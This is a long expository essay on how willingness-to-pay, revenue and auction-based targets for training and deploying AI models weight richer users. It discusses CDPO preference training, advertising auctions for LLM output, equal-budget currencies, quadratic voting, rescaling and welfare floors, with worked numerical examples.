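In the top and bottom rows, a utilitarian reaches the same decision whether or not the government would transfer money through taxes. The dispute concerns the middle row. For example, the lecture slides *Topic 2* (Hendren, 2020) describe a policy that the rich would pay $1.50 to have and the poor would pay $0.50 to prevent. The ratio of these amounts is three, so the policy is good if the rich compensate the poor through the tax system and bad otherwise.

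The range of disputed cases widens if η is higher, with the upper limit rising to about 20 at η = 1.3. It also widens if the benefit shrinks as people earn more, because Hylland and Zeckhauser's proof implies that the lower limit then falls to 1. A legislature that sets taxes and approves projects together can make the transfer itself, but a transport agency has to predict what the legislature will do. If the agency expects taxes to stay as they are, it should use the utilitarian weights.

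## What would an AI system favour if its target were weighted by payment?

A company that develops an AI model is in much the same position as a transport agency that cannot set taxes. Its choices help some people and harm others, and it can't count on anyone to compensate the losers.

Suppose that 100 people share one model. Ninety of them earn $30,000 a year, ten earn $300,000, and all have logarithmic utility. The company is considering a change to the model's default behaviour, which would make it answer questions about money as if the user had investments and an accountant. Each richer user would gain a small amount of utility, d, and each of the others would lose d/2. With logarithmic utility, the value of a small change in dollars is the change in utility multiplied by income:

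| | Change for each person | Total in utility | Total in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 users on $300,000 | +d | +10d | +3.0 million × d |
| 90 users on $30,000 | −d/2 | −45d | −1.35 million × d |
| Everyone | | −35d | +1.65 million × d |

If d is 0.001, each richer user would pay $300 for the change, and each of the others would need $15 to accept it. A company with a payment-weighted target compares the totals, $3,000 and $1,350, and makes the change. If it counted everyone's utility equally, it would compare a gain of 10d with a loss of 45d and leave the model unchanged.

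The target would still favour the change if each of the 90 lost as much as 1.1d, which is more than each richer user gains. If everyone's utility counted equally, the limit would be 0.11d. The result depends on η because the target multiplies each person's utility by y^η. At η = 0.5, the 90 users' losses would outweigh the gains even when measured in dollars, so the two methods would agree. They disagree whenever η is above about 0.65.

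### Training on willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum's method of training on WTP shows how money could enter such a target. They prove that rankings alone cannot always identify the model a developer would prefer. Suppose model A gives better medical advice and model B writes more polished sentences. One developer cares more about medicine and prefers A, while another cares more about polish and prefers B. Both rank the two responses to each prompt the same way, so they produce identical data. Any training algorithm that uses only rankings must give both developers the same model, which will be wrong for one of them.

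Whitfill and Slocum found that ordinary training does make such trade-offs. They tracked 100 test comparisons during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that makes a model more likely to give the response people preferred. Overall performance improved, but the model did worse on 27 per cent of the comparisons than it had before training. The data contained no information about which losses were acceptable.

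Developers can try to infer the size of an improvement from how often people choose it. Under the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, a response that wins 95 per cent of the time is better by a wider margin than one that wins 60 per cent of the time. But nearly everyone would choose a response with no spelling mistake over the same response with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice. The formula therefore gives these two improvements the same importance. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair of responses, so the frequencies are unknown.

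Whitfill and Slocum instead use the labeler's WTP for the better response, w. They give every response a numerical reward, choosing the rewards that make the total of this expression as small as possible:

(reward of better response − reward of worse response − w)²

A $5 improvement should therefore add five times as much reward as a $1 improvement. In the last step, they train the model to maximise its average reward. They prove that, with enough data and quasi-linear utility, this selects the best model available. They also derive a version that needs less compute, cardinal DPO (CDPO), which trains the model on the amounts directly.

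The 25,000 judgments came from five labelers, undergraduates and experienced freelancers who earned about $15 an hour. One labeler put a high value of 6.34 on replacing an error message with a real answer about data structures, while a slightly fuller definition of "nuclear family" got a low value of 0.13. Naming an amount took 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing a response. Some labelers stated values relative to a reference improvement worth 1, so not all of the judgments are strictly about money.

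The table compares CDPO with ordinary DPO.

| Test | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the model the labeler prefers overall | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Gives the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by WTP | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Gives the preferred response when the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Gives the preferred response when the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
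| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first row is the best evidence for CDPO. Whitfill and Slocum constructed pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could judge each model as a whole as well as its individual responses. CDPO and DPO disagreed in 48 of 401 cases. In those cases, CDPO selected a model the labeler was happy with 92 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for DPO.

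The other rows come from full training runs on a small model. CDPO was no better at giving the preferred response, but it did better on the responses that mattered more to labelers and worse on style. The size of its advantage is uncertain, since it was about 4 points in the WTP-weighted test but 28 when Whitfill and Slocum let the model move further from its starting point during training. On benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods were almost equal.

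They also ran a simulation in which a scoring model took the place of people, and CDPO's average score was 50 per cent higher than DPO's. CDPO used the scoring model's measure of how much better each response was, while DPO used only which response was better. The same model then graded the results. The simulation therefore shows that accurate information about the size of improvements is useful, but not that people can provide it.

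### Whose preferences the labels represent

Assuming quasi-linear utility is harmless for each labeler separately, since the sums of money are small. Whitfill and Slocum treat all the labels as evidence of the developer's own preference, so their method raises no question of distribution. But the developer still has to decide how much that preference should depend on what happens to each user.

Whitfill and Slocum rescale each labeler's amounts by dividing them by the standard deviation of that labeler's amounts. Suppose Clara offers $10, $20 and $60 for three improvements, and Ben offers $1, $2 and $6 for the same three. After the division, their numbers are identical. Whitfill and Slocum justify this step with a proof that multiplying all of one person's rewards by the same positive number leaves that person's preferences unchanged. But when a developer pools several people's labels, the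 multipliers determine how much influence each person has.

Rescaling helps in Clara and Ben's case because her higher income multiplies all her small payments by roughly the same factor, which the division removes. But the division would also remove the difference between their payments if they had equal incomes and Clara cared ten times as much about every improvement.

Whitfill and Slocum did not test for wealth effects, and five labelers would have been too few to do so. Their results therefore don't show how much labelers' incomes would influence a model. In theory, if a company collected WTP from the 100 users above and trained a model on the unscaled dollar amounts, the model would learn to answer as if every user had an accountant.

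### Auctions for a model's output

An auction can let people outside the company pay to change what a model writes. Much of the research on these auctions concerns advertising, and it largely began with a design by Dütting and colleagues that blends the advertisers' language models word by word in proportion to their bids. Suppose one advertiser's model gives "beach" a probability of 80 per cent and "city" 20 per cent, and a competitor's gives the reverse. If the first bids $3 and the second bids $1, the blended model writes "beach" 65 per cent of the time.

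Dütting and colleagues assume that advertisers can rank possible blends, but not that they can put a dollar value on each, so the auction does not maximise total dollar value. It chooses the blend with the smallest total distance from the advertisers' own predictions, measuring distance by Kullback-Leibler divergence and weighting each advertiser's distance by its bid. Payments work as in a second-price auction, in which the winner of a single item pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

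Bidding word by word has practical drawbacks. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) notes that it requires a lot of communication with advertisers and suggests that they bid on the finished text instead. An advertiser might also pay to influence the words "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" and then lose the auction for the next word, which would have been its brand name. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) gives this example and proposes an auction over whole replies. It maximises:

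total value to the advertisers − τ × distance from the reference model

The reference model gives the answers users would get without advertising, and τ sets how strongly the auction penalises departures from those answers. Suppose the reference model recommends the cheapest airline 90 per cent of the time and a more expensive one 10 per cent of the time. If the expensive airline values a recommendation at 10 cents and τ is 5 cents, the auction raises its share to 45 per cent. If the airline values a recommendation at 20 cents, its share rises to 86 per cent.

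The user does not bid in this auction. If a recommendation is worth 20 cents to the airline and costs a traveller $50 in higher fares, the $50 does not appear in the total. Her interests count only through τ and the reference model. A high τ can protect her, but the auctioneer sets τ and has less influence to sell when it is higher.

More recent designs have the same limitation. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) selects the placements with the highest estimated "social welfare", which it calculates from advertisers' bids and how well each advertisement fits the response. It uses a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, in which winners pay for the losses they cause to other bidders but not for any loss to the reader, who is not a bidder. In *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, the auctioneer aims to maximise expected revenue while ensuring that truthful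 bidding is each advertiser's best strategy and that no advertiser loses by taking part.

Choosing among several finished responses also requires more computation as the number of advertisers grows. *LLM-Auction* avoids this by training the model to take bids into account as it writes. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) extends the approach to images, so several winners can appear in one banner. It mainly aims to increase the total value of the banner auctions companies already run, rather than to bring advertising into chatbots.

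Users' incomes can still affect the result, because advertisers will bid more to reach people who spend more. Suppose a travel company earns $400 on a luxury holiday and $40 on a cheap one, and one in a hundred readers books the holiday recommended to them. Each recommendation is then worth $4 to the company for the luxury holiday and 40 cents for the cheap one. The company's bids would give the luxury holiday more influence even if readers who were recommended the cheap one benefited more.

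### Who pays for AI services

A company that chooses between versions of a product by revenue does not need to ask anyone about their willingness to pay. But most users provide no revenue directly. Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that about one in twelve of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pays, including people with business subscriptions.

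In the United States, about half of adults use chatbots (Pew Research Center, 2026). Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026), which is based on customers' payments, finds that only about 3 per cent of households pay for AI services, at a median of $20 a month. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports a figure of 2 per cent from another bank, PNC. In a survey for Parks Associates' *AI is moving beyond free*, 22 per cent of consumers in households with internet access said they used a paid version. Some of them may have access through an employer, which the banks' household data would mostly miss.

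Richer households are more likely to pay, but the gap is much smaller than the gap in their incomes. Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens* reports that about 5 per cent of consumers with incomes above $150,000 bought a subscription in early 2026, compared with 2.4 to 3.7 per cent in the lower income groups. If every subscriber paid the same price, the average person in the top group would therefore count for about twice as much as the average person in the lowest.

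A flat price limits the advantage of the rich because a subscriber on $30,000 pays the same $20 as one on $300,000. In the example with 100 users, suppose all ten richer users subscribe and the company weights each person's change in utility by what that person actually pays. The company will then make the change only if fewer than 20 of the other 90 subscribe. This target is less biased towards high incomes than one based on WTP, but it gives no weight to people who do not subscribe.

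Large customers also pay far more than individuals. PitchBook (2026) reports that businesses provide 80 per cent of the revenue of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and that more than 1,000 customers have contracts worth over $1 million a year. A target weighted by Anthropic's revenue would mostly reflect what businesses want, since a contract worth $1 million a year would count as much as about 4,200 subscriptions at $20 a month.

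Counting users equally would not represent the public either. In March and April 2026, the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked Americans which AI services they had used in the past week. About 50 per cent of adults live in households with incomes of at least $100,000, but the share was 80 per cent among Claude's users, 60 per cent among ChatGPT's and 37 per cent among Meta AI's. Adults in households above $100,000 were about 1.7 times as likely as those in households below $50,000 to use ChatGPT, and six times as likely to use Claude. The figure for Claude is less certain because it is based on only 201 users.

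### Revenue and the customer who might leave

Revenue changes only when somebody pays a different amount, so maximising revenue can lead to different product choices from maximising total WTP. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and is worth $500 a month to Clara and $21 to Ben. An update would make it worth $100 more to Clara and $2 less to Ben. Their total WTP would rise by $98, but revenue would fall by $20, because Ben would cancel and Clara would pay the same as before. A company that looked only at revenue would reject the update.

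Targeting revenue protects the poorer customer in this case, but only because he is close to leaving. If a third person values the service at $5 and uses the free version, subscription revenue would be the same whether the update helped or harmed her. Customers with no good alternative also have little influence, because they will keep paying even if an update makes the service worse for them.

The more closely a company matches each customer's price to what that customer would pay, the more its revenue will resemble the sum of WTP. If it could charge Clara $500 for the old version and $600 for the new one, it would gain $100 from her and lose $21 from Ben, who would cancel unless it lowered his price. Expensive plans, negotiated contracts and auctions bring prices closer to what each customer would pay. Bank of America Institute finds that about 60 per cent of the households that pay for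 AI spend $20 a month or less, while 7 per cent spend more than $100.

Companies also have to choose between revenue today and more users who may pay later. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) says that OpenAI reportedly wants employees to look for ways to raise short-term revenue instead of expanding its user base. A company that wants more users at least has a reason to care about people who pay nothing, even if it ultimately aims to earn money from them.

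### When payment is a good guide

For many AI services, it is reasonable to charge what the service costs and let people decide whether to buy it. If Ben would pay $20 for a longer analysis of his own business, and the extra computing costs $15, he is better off buying it. His income does not distort the decision, because the money is his own. His purchase also does not force anyone else to accept a different model.

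Priority during busy periods is close to this case, but people in a queue do affect each other. In the inference auctions of Harris and colleagues, requests that begin with the same text run together so that the system can reuse calculations. The auction orders these groups by their average bid and charges users by the VCG rule. In their experiments, this increased the schedule's total dollar value without losing the speed gained from reusing calculations.

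Suppose Clara bids $1 to go first and Ben bids 30 cents, with no other requests waiting. Clara wins and pays 30 cents, the amount Ben would have paid to avoid the delay, but the money goes to the provider rather than to Ben. With logarithmic utility, going first would have helped Ben three times as much as it helped Clara. For a short wait this hardly matters, and a provider can use the income to buy more computers. It would matter more if people with lower incomes regularly had to wait for urgent help.

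Payment also provides evidence that is missing from ratings. People can tell a company that a feature is extremely important without giving anything up, so they have little reason to be careful. Someone who pays $20 for it has to give up something else. Among people with similar incomes, larger payments are therefore good evidence of stronger preferences, as long as the buyers understand what they are getting. The amounts in Whitfill and Slocum's study lack this advantage because nobody actually paid them, though the study cites earlier research in which hypothetical and real payments were not very different.

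When the buyer is a company, its payment may represent the demand of many people who are not rich. For example, if a discount grocer used a model to keep its shelves better stocked, each of its million customers might pay 50 cents more a year. The grocer could then pay up to $500,000 a year for the model. A jeweller with 1,000 wealthy clients, each willing to pay $100 more a year, could pay only $100,000. Without further information, the size of a company's bid therefore doesn't show whether its customers are rich.

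But the grocer's bid still depends on how much money its customers have. If they were ten times as rich and gained the same utility, they might pay $5 each, and the grocer could bid $5 million. Companies also buy products that their customers or workers would rather they didn't, such as software that finds people who will tolerate a higher price. A company's bid for that software measures its profit and leaves out the harm to the people who pay more.

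Finally, revenue from some users can pay for services to others. OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 per cent in July 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). In August it removed the limit on text messages for free users of ChatGPT, according to the Chinese news portal Sina's *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗？* (2026). People who cannot afford a subscription benefit from such decisions, and a company without enough revenue would find it hard to keep making them.

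In the example with 100 users, this could make everyone better off. Suppose d is 0.001, and the company raises its prices enough to capture half of the richer users' $3,000 gain. If it spent this $1,500 on better service for the other 90, and they valued the service at what it cost, each would gain about $17 and lose $15. The Kaldor-Hicks test requires only that this be possible, but the 90 users will be worse off unless the company does it.

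Low or absent prices also make payment a poor measure of how much people benefit. Ruan (2026) observes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that the price of an abundant digital good can approach zero even when its benefit is immense. Ruan therefore treats prices and profits as partial signals of value. A free chatbot that helps someone understand a medical letter may do a lot of good without adding to revenue.

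### One behaviour for payers and non-payers

Payment works well for a longer analysis or a faster response because one person's purchase has little effect on others. But every user gets a model's default behaviour, whether or not they pay. A company can sometimes avoid conflict over the default by letting users choose. If users could tell the model whether they have investments, the ten richer users would get their preferred answers and the other 90 would lose nothing. But a setting cannot help people affected by someone else's use of the model.

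Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, and socially aligned if they are consistent with the broader goals of society, including the welfare of everyone the system affects. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation system to increase engagement on a social network, finds that it also makes political polarisation much worse, and leaves it running. The system does what he wants, but it is not socially aligned.

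They attribute the difference mainly to externalities, uncompensated effects on people who have not agreed to them. For example, an employer pays for a hiring system, but the applicants do not. If the system saves the employer an hour but wrongly rejects a good applicant, the saving may lead to another sale for the developer, while the applicant's loss does not appear in the developer's accounts. Better training towards a payment-weighted target would not correct this, because the system would already be doing what its buyer pays for.

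Korinek and Balwit want a system to strike the balance that society would choose, even if that means not avoiding every externality. They discuss social welfare functions as a way to describe that balance. One adds up everyone's utility. Another, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, aims to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. If utility rises in proportion to consumption, which is the quasi-linear assumption applied to a whole society, then maximising total utility means maximising total consumption "without any regard for distributive concerns".

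For the shared model, the change fails the utilitarian rule because the total falls by 35d. It fails the Rawlsian rule because the users on $30,000 are already worse off than the others and would lose more. It passes only the rule that maximises total consumption.

Korinek and Balwit doubt that society could ever agree on a complete ranking of outcomes, so in practice they would call a system socially aligned if it respects the rankings that people generally agree on. This standard rules out a system that kills people for profit, but it may not settle whether a chatbot should assume that its users have accountants. Where people disagree, the company is free to choose, and if it chooses by revenue, it adopts a particular set of weights without having to defend them.

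They suggest several ways to make developers consider people who do not pay. One is to tax a harmful use and give the money to those it harms. In the example, a fee of $135 from each richer user would provide $15 for each of the other 90 people. Each richer user would still be $165 better off, so they would accept the fee. This could work when the harm is a measurable loss of money, but it would be harder to set a fee for worse political debate or unfair treatment of job applicants.

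Another proposal is to require impact assessments for AI systems that have broad effects on society or receive public money, as governments already do for roads and pipelines. The developer would have to find out how its system affects people who never become customers, which it cannot learn from its sales records.

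## Can strength of preference be counted without counting wealth?

A developer can let people express what matters to them without asking what they would pay. The simplest way is a vote. If the 100 users of the shared model voted on the new default, the 90 poorer users would rightly reject it. But they would also reject it if each richer user gained 20d, even though the total gain of 200d would far exceed the loss of 45d. Voting gives the rich no advantage, but it doesn't measure how much anyone cares. A better method would measure this without rewarding people for being rich or for lying.

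### An auction with invented money

Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks in the United States, faced this problem. Until 2005 it offered each truckload of food to the food bank at the front of a queue, which lost its turn even if it refused the load. The Idaho food bank might be offered potatoes when its warehouse was already full of them. The charity could not match loads to needs much better, because food banks got about three quarters of their food from other donors and it knew little about those supplies.

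*How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the replacement, a market in which food banks bid with an invented currency called shares. Prendergast, an economist, was on the committee that designed it. The committee rejected real money because food banks in wealthy areas, or with better fundraisers, would have had more to spend. John Arnold, a food bank director on the committee, opposed markets altogether and told Prendergast that he ran a food bank because he was a socialist.

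Food banks submit sealed bids in two auctions every weekday, and the winner gives up the shares it bid. Each night Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day, roughly in proportion to the number of poor people in each food bank's area, so budgets are about equal per client. Food banks can save shares but cannot exchange them for money. Smaller food banks can borrow shares or bid jointly for part of a load. Bids for unpopular food can be as low as −2,000 shares, in which case the food bank receives shares for taking the load.

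The prices revealed preferences that the queue had hidden. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, largely because food banks already had plenty of produce. Prendergast finds that food banks with few other sources bought large quantities of cheap food, and received 66 per cent more of the cheaper foods and 10 per cent more of the expensive ones than they had under the queue. Food banks with more food left some of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else. Arnold became one of the system's keenest users.

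Prendergast's *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022) estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year. Altmann's *Choice by Design* puts the welfare gain at the equivalent of 32.7 per cent more food, with 88 per cent of food banks better off. Only 36 per cent of this gain comes from letting food banks signal how strongly they want a load, while 48 per cent comes from offering many loads at once, so that each food bank can see what else is available. A charity could therefore get some of the benefit without measuring strength of preference.

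A bid in shares follows the same formula as WTP:

bid ≈ gain in utility / value of one more share to the bidder

Equal budgets prevent income from affecting the second term, but the term still depends on what else the bidder needs. Suppose Clara and Ben each have 100 credits, and Clara has one urgent task while Ben has ten. She can bid 100 for hers but he can bid only 10 for each of his, so he will lose to her even if each of his tasks matters as much as hers. Feeding America reduces this problem by giving more shares to food banks with more poor clients, so it still relies on its own measure of need.

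For bids to reflect strength of preference, bidders must also have a reason to save the currency. Feeding America receives over a million pounds of food a day, and the same food banks will be bidding next year, so a share spent on cereal today can't be spent on other food later. In a single auction for a single item, everyone would bid their whole budget, and the bids would reveal nothing about how much each bidder wanted the item.

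Sealed bids prevent large food banks from assigning someone to outbid the others at the last minute. But because winners pay what they bid, a food bank still gains by guessing how little it needs to offer. Prendergast argued for charging winners the second-highest bid instead, but the committee preferred a rule that was easier to understand.

### Equal budgets for AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes a similar system for AI agents that act on behalf of users. Each user would receive the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources, such as computing power, datasets or a place at the front of the queue. If two agents want the same holiday apartment, one could give way in return for currency and spend it on something its user cares about more. The loser actually receives compensation, which the Kaldor-Hicks test does not require.

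The idea comes from Ronald Dworkin, who denied that wealth is a value. A distribution passes his "envy test" if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. If everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, the resulting distribution passes, because anyone who preferred another person's purchases could have bought them instead.

Wealth could still affect outcomes through the quality of the agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users, so Clara's expensive agent might get more for 100 credits than Ben's cheap one. People without agents would have no say unless a separate process represented them. The currency would also need a connection to ordinary money, since agents will deal with ordinary businesses. If that connection let Clara buy extra credits, the budgets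 would no longer be equal. Feeding America avoids this by banning exchange between its currency and ordinary money, which is easier for a charity with 210 members than for a market with millions of users.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets people buy votes at a cost equal to the square of the number they buy. One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Each extra vote costs more than the last, so people stop buying when the next vote would cost more than it is worth to them.

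If voters pay in money, and p is the chance that one more vote changes the result, a person buys:

votes ≈ p × g / (2 × u′(y))

Since g / u′(y) is her WTP, this is WTP multiplied by p/2. With logarithmic utility, Clara buys ten times as many votes as Ben for an equal gain in utility. She pays 100 times as much as he does, but being rich is still an advantage because the rising price only makes votes proportional to WTP. The option with the higher total WTP will therefore tend to win.

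In the other version, everyone receives the same number of credits to divide between several issues. With 100 credits, and issues that are equally close, a person's best choice is:

votes on an issue = 10 × her stake in it / √(sum of her squared stakes)

If Ben has stakes of 3 and 4 in two issues, he buys 6 and 8 votes, using 36 and 64 credits. If Clara's stakes are 0.3 and 0.4, she also buys 6 and 8. Her income gives her no advantage, but Ben can't show that he cares ten times as much about both issues. Credits therefore show which issues matter most to each person, but not who has the most at stake.

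The rule also favours votes that are spread across several people or accounts. One person spends 100 credits to get ten votes, while ten people who buy one each spend 10 in total. A voter with ten fake accounts can therefore get ten votes for a tenth of the credits, and a rich voter could pay nine others to vote her way. Whoever chooses the issues also has influence. If the organiser adds a third issue in which Ben's stake is 12, his best choice on the first two falls from 6 and 8 votes to about 2 and 3.

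### Putting everyone on the same scale

An analyst can remove differences in scale directly by dividing each person's reported values by their range, so that everyone's worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1. Whitfill and Slocum's division by the standard deviation works similarly. For small gains, WTP is y^η times the gain in utility, so the effect of income cancels:

rescaled gain = (y^η × gain) / (y^η × range of gains) = gain / range of gains

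Rescaling also removes real differences in how much people care. Each of the two footbridges now scores 1 for one person and 0 for the other, so they tie, although Ben's would do five times as much good. With only two options, adding up rescaled values gives the same result as a majority vote.

Intensity affects the result only when the scale includes outcomes besides the two being compared. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use an example in which one option gives four children 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000, but leaves a fifth child to die of a curable illness. If the scale covers only these two options, the extra toys win by four to one. If it also includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, an extra toy is only a tiny fraction of each child's range, and the cure wins.

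Peitler and Schlag show that slightly weakening Arrow's conditions allows preferences to be combined in one of two ways. Both rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, then add them up. The first sets the scale by the range of options currently available, and they recommend it for bargaining. The second, which they recommend for policy, uses every outcome possible in the setting. They warn that a planner who could choose the range freely could justify almost any decision. For example, an opponent of Ben's bridge could add an option that would be disastrous for Ben, making the bridge look unimportant to him by comparison.

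They also object to total consumer surplus because it depends on which good serves as money. Suppose Ann values an apple at $3 and Ben values one at 50 cents. One option gives Ann an apple, and another gives Ben $2. Ann's option is worth more in dollars (3 to 2), but Ben's is worth more in apples (4 to 1). Values rescaled to run from 0 to 1 avoid this problem because they have no unit.

The main example is a monopolist that sells to students and adults and has no production cost per unit. It would charge students $20 and adults $35 if it could set separate prices, and would charge everyone $30 if the government banned them. The rescaled scores run from 0, for consumers who buy nothing, to 1, for consumers who pay only the cost of production.

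| | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Total surplus | Students' score | Adults' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One price | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

Total surplus is higher with a single price, which would make everyone better off if the adults paid the students between $7,500 and $18,750. But nobody normally makes such payments. If the groups are the same size, the rescaled scores are higher overall with separate prices. They are higher overall with a single price only if students are less than about 29 per cent of the population.

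In this case, rescaling counts a dollar of adults' surplus about a sixth as much as a dollar of students' surplus. That is reasonable if adults would pay more because they are richer, but a mistake if the product is a medicine that they need more. The numbers in the table would be the same either way. Rescaling also encourages people to exaggerate, since someone who knows which two options are nearly tied can report one as her best outcome and the other as her worst.

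### Prices or equal rations

A planner can also decide how to distribute a good without measuring anyone's preferences. The choice is often between charging a price, which favours people who want the good most and people with more money, and giving everyone the same ration, which favours neither group. In *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective...?*, Weitzman (1977) works out when each is better.

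Weitzman defines the ideal distribution as what people would buy if they all had the same income. He assumes that demand is linear and that need is unrelated to income. Prices then come closer to the ideal when:

variance in demand due to need > variance in demand due to income

In the table, a town can give its residents an average of 10 hours of legal advice each. People with a high need should get 14 hours and the others 6. At the market price, being rich or poor changes how many hours a person buys by 3 in one case and by 5 in the other.

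| | Ideal | Ration | Price, smaller income effect | Price, larger income effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, high need | 14 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Poor, low need | 6 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Rich, high need | 14 | 10 | 17 | 19 |
| Rich, low need | 6 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Average squared error | | 16 | 9 | 25 |

Prices do better than rations with the smaller income effect, but rations do better with the larger one, because a rich person with little need then gets more advice than a poor person with great need.

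Weitzman's condition is unusually easy to check. Prices are better than equal limits if the variance in purchases among people with the same income makes up more than half of the variance in the whole population. In the table, that share is 64 per cent in the first case and 39 per cent in the second. An AI provider short of computing power could make the same comparison before choosing between higher prices and equal limits, if it knew its users' incomes.

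The model leaves out what happens to the money buyers pay, which Weitzman admits may matter more than anything else. Suppose a town has ten heaters. Ten people like Clara would each pay up to $100 for one, and ten people like Ben would each pay up to $50. With logarithmic utility, someone like Ben would gain five times as much from a heater as someone like Clara. At a price of $60, the people like Clara buy all ten. At $30, all 20 people want one, and a lottery gives about half the heaters to each group.

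| | Buyers' total utility if a rich seller keeps the money | If all 20 people share the money equally |
|---|---|---|
| Price of $60 | 0.0020 | 0.0185 |
| Price of $30 with a lottery | 0.0068 | 0.0150 |

The lottery is better if the money goes to a rich seller, but the higher price is better if the 20 people share it. Each Ben would then rather have $30 than $15 plus an even chance of buying a heater for $20 less than it is worth to him.

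In *Redistribution through markets*, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021) study the general case, in which a planner can design the whole market. They find that the market price is not always best, and that the best alternative depends on where the inequality lies. If buyers are much richer than sellers, or the reverse, the planner should charge buyers more than sellers receive and divide the difference equally among everyone on the poorer side. If inequality is large among the buyers or among the sellers, it may be best to control the price, even though some people will then be unable to trade.

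Rationing can help in the second case because people's choices reveal something about their need for money. A planner could sell some heaters at a high price and the rest at a low price by lottery. Someone who badly needs cash is more likely to choose the lottery, even if she wants a heater as much as a richer buyer does. The planner can then direct help to her without asking what she earns.

### Weighting bids by income

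When a planner does know people's incomes, distributional weights can correct their bids. In the earlier queue, Clara bid $1 to go first and Ben bid 30 cents. With η = 1 and a reference income of $20,000, Ben's weight is 1 and Clara's is 0.1, so her bid counts as 10 cents. Ben wins and pays 10 cents, the lowest bid that would still have won.

This preserves the full strength of each preference and, if the estimate of η is right, removes the effect of income. Neither of them can gain by misreporting what the place is worth to them, but Clara can gain by misreporting her income. If she says she earns $20,000, her bid counts in full, and she wins the place for 30 cents. At η = 1.3, the same lie would make her bids count 20 times as much. She could also pay Ben to bid for her.

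Setting the weights therefore requires reliable records of income, and ideally of wealth and household size. A tax authority has some of this information, but an AI company usually does not, and many users would object to providing it. Even perfect records would miss some differences, such as high medical costs. Dworczak and colleagues treat both the value of an extra dollar and the value of the good as each person's private information. Cruder weights, such as student discounts or lower prices in poorer countries, are harder to abuse but less accurate. For example, a student with rich parents gets the same discount as one who supports a family.

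### Limits on harm

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start from choices instead of payments. They estimate how much each person values different features of an outcome from the options that person chose. They then calculate a model's "impact", which records how far its decisions move each feature, on average, compared with tossing a coin. A person's welfare from the model is:

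sum over features of (her value for the feature × the model's impact on it)

A developer can look for the model with the highest total welfare while requiring that nobody falls below a chosen minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a minimum has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. The weights depend on who would be harmed, so the developer doesn't need to know anyone's income.

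A model might have to choose between two styles of answer, where two users would each gain 4 points from style A compared with style B and a third would lose 6. Always using A gives the highest total. Compared with choosing by coin toss, it leaves the first two users 2 points better off each and the third 3 points worse off, for a total gain of 1. If no user may end up more than 1 point worse off than under the coin toss, the model can use A at most two thirds of the time, and the total gain falls to about 0.33. The developer can set minimums for groups in the same way, although a group's average can hide members who do badly.

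People might lie about their preferences to influence the model. One way to prevent this is to record only which option each person prefers on each question. For example, the model could answer each question as a randomly chosen person would. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that standard training on pooled human judgments has nearly the same effect when people choose consistently. In the example, the random method would make the model use A two thirds of the time, however much the third user disliked it. If her loss were 10 instead of 6, always using B would be best, but the model would still use A just as often. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from this method has no limit when most people slightly prefer one option and a few strongly prefer the other.

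They tested the methods on four sets of real choices, using fitted preferences rather than training new language models. The table shows how often the fitted preferences predicted choices not used to fit them, and how much total welfare the random method lost compared with the best possible model.

| Choices | Correct predictions | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should receive a kidney | 87.8% | 15.7% |
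| Which chatbot response is better | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Which organisation should receive donated food | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Whom a vehicle should spare in an accident | 60.1% | 41.8% |

Wojtowicz and colleagues consider these losses limited, but 16 to 42 per cent of the possible welfare seems a lot to give up for honest answers. Part of the loss comes from the randomness, and a majority vote on each question would also give people no reason to lie. The last figure is the least reliable, because the fitted preferences predicted those choices only slightly better than chance.

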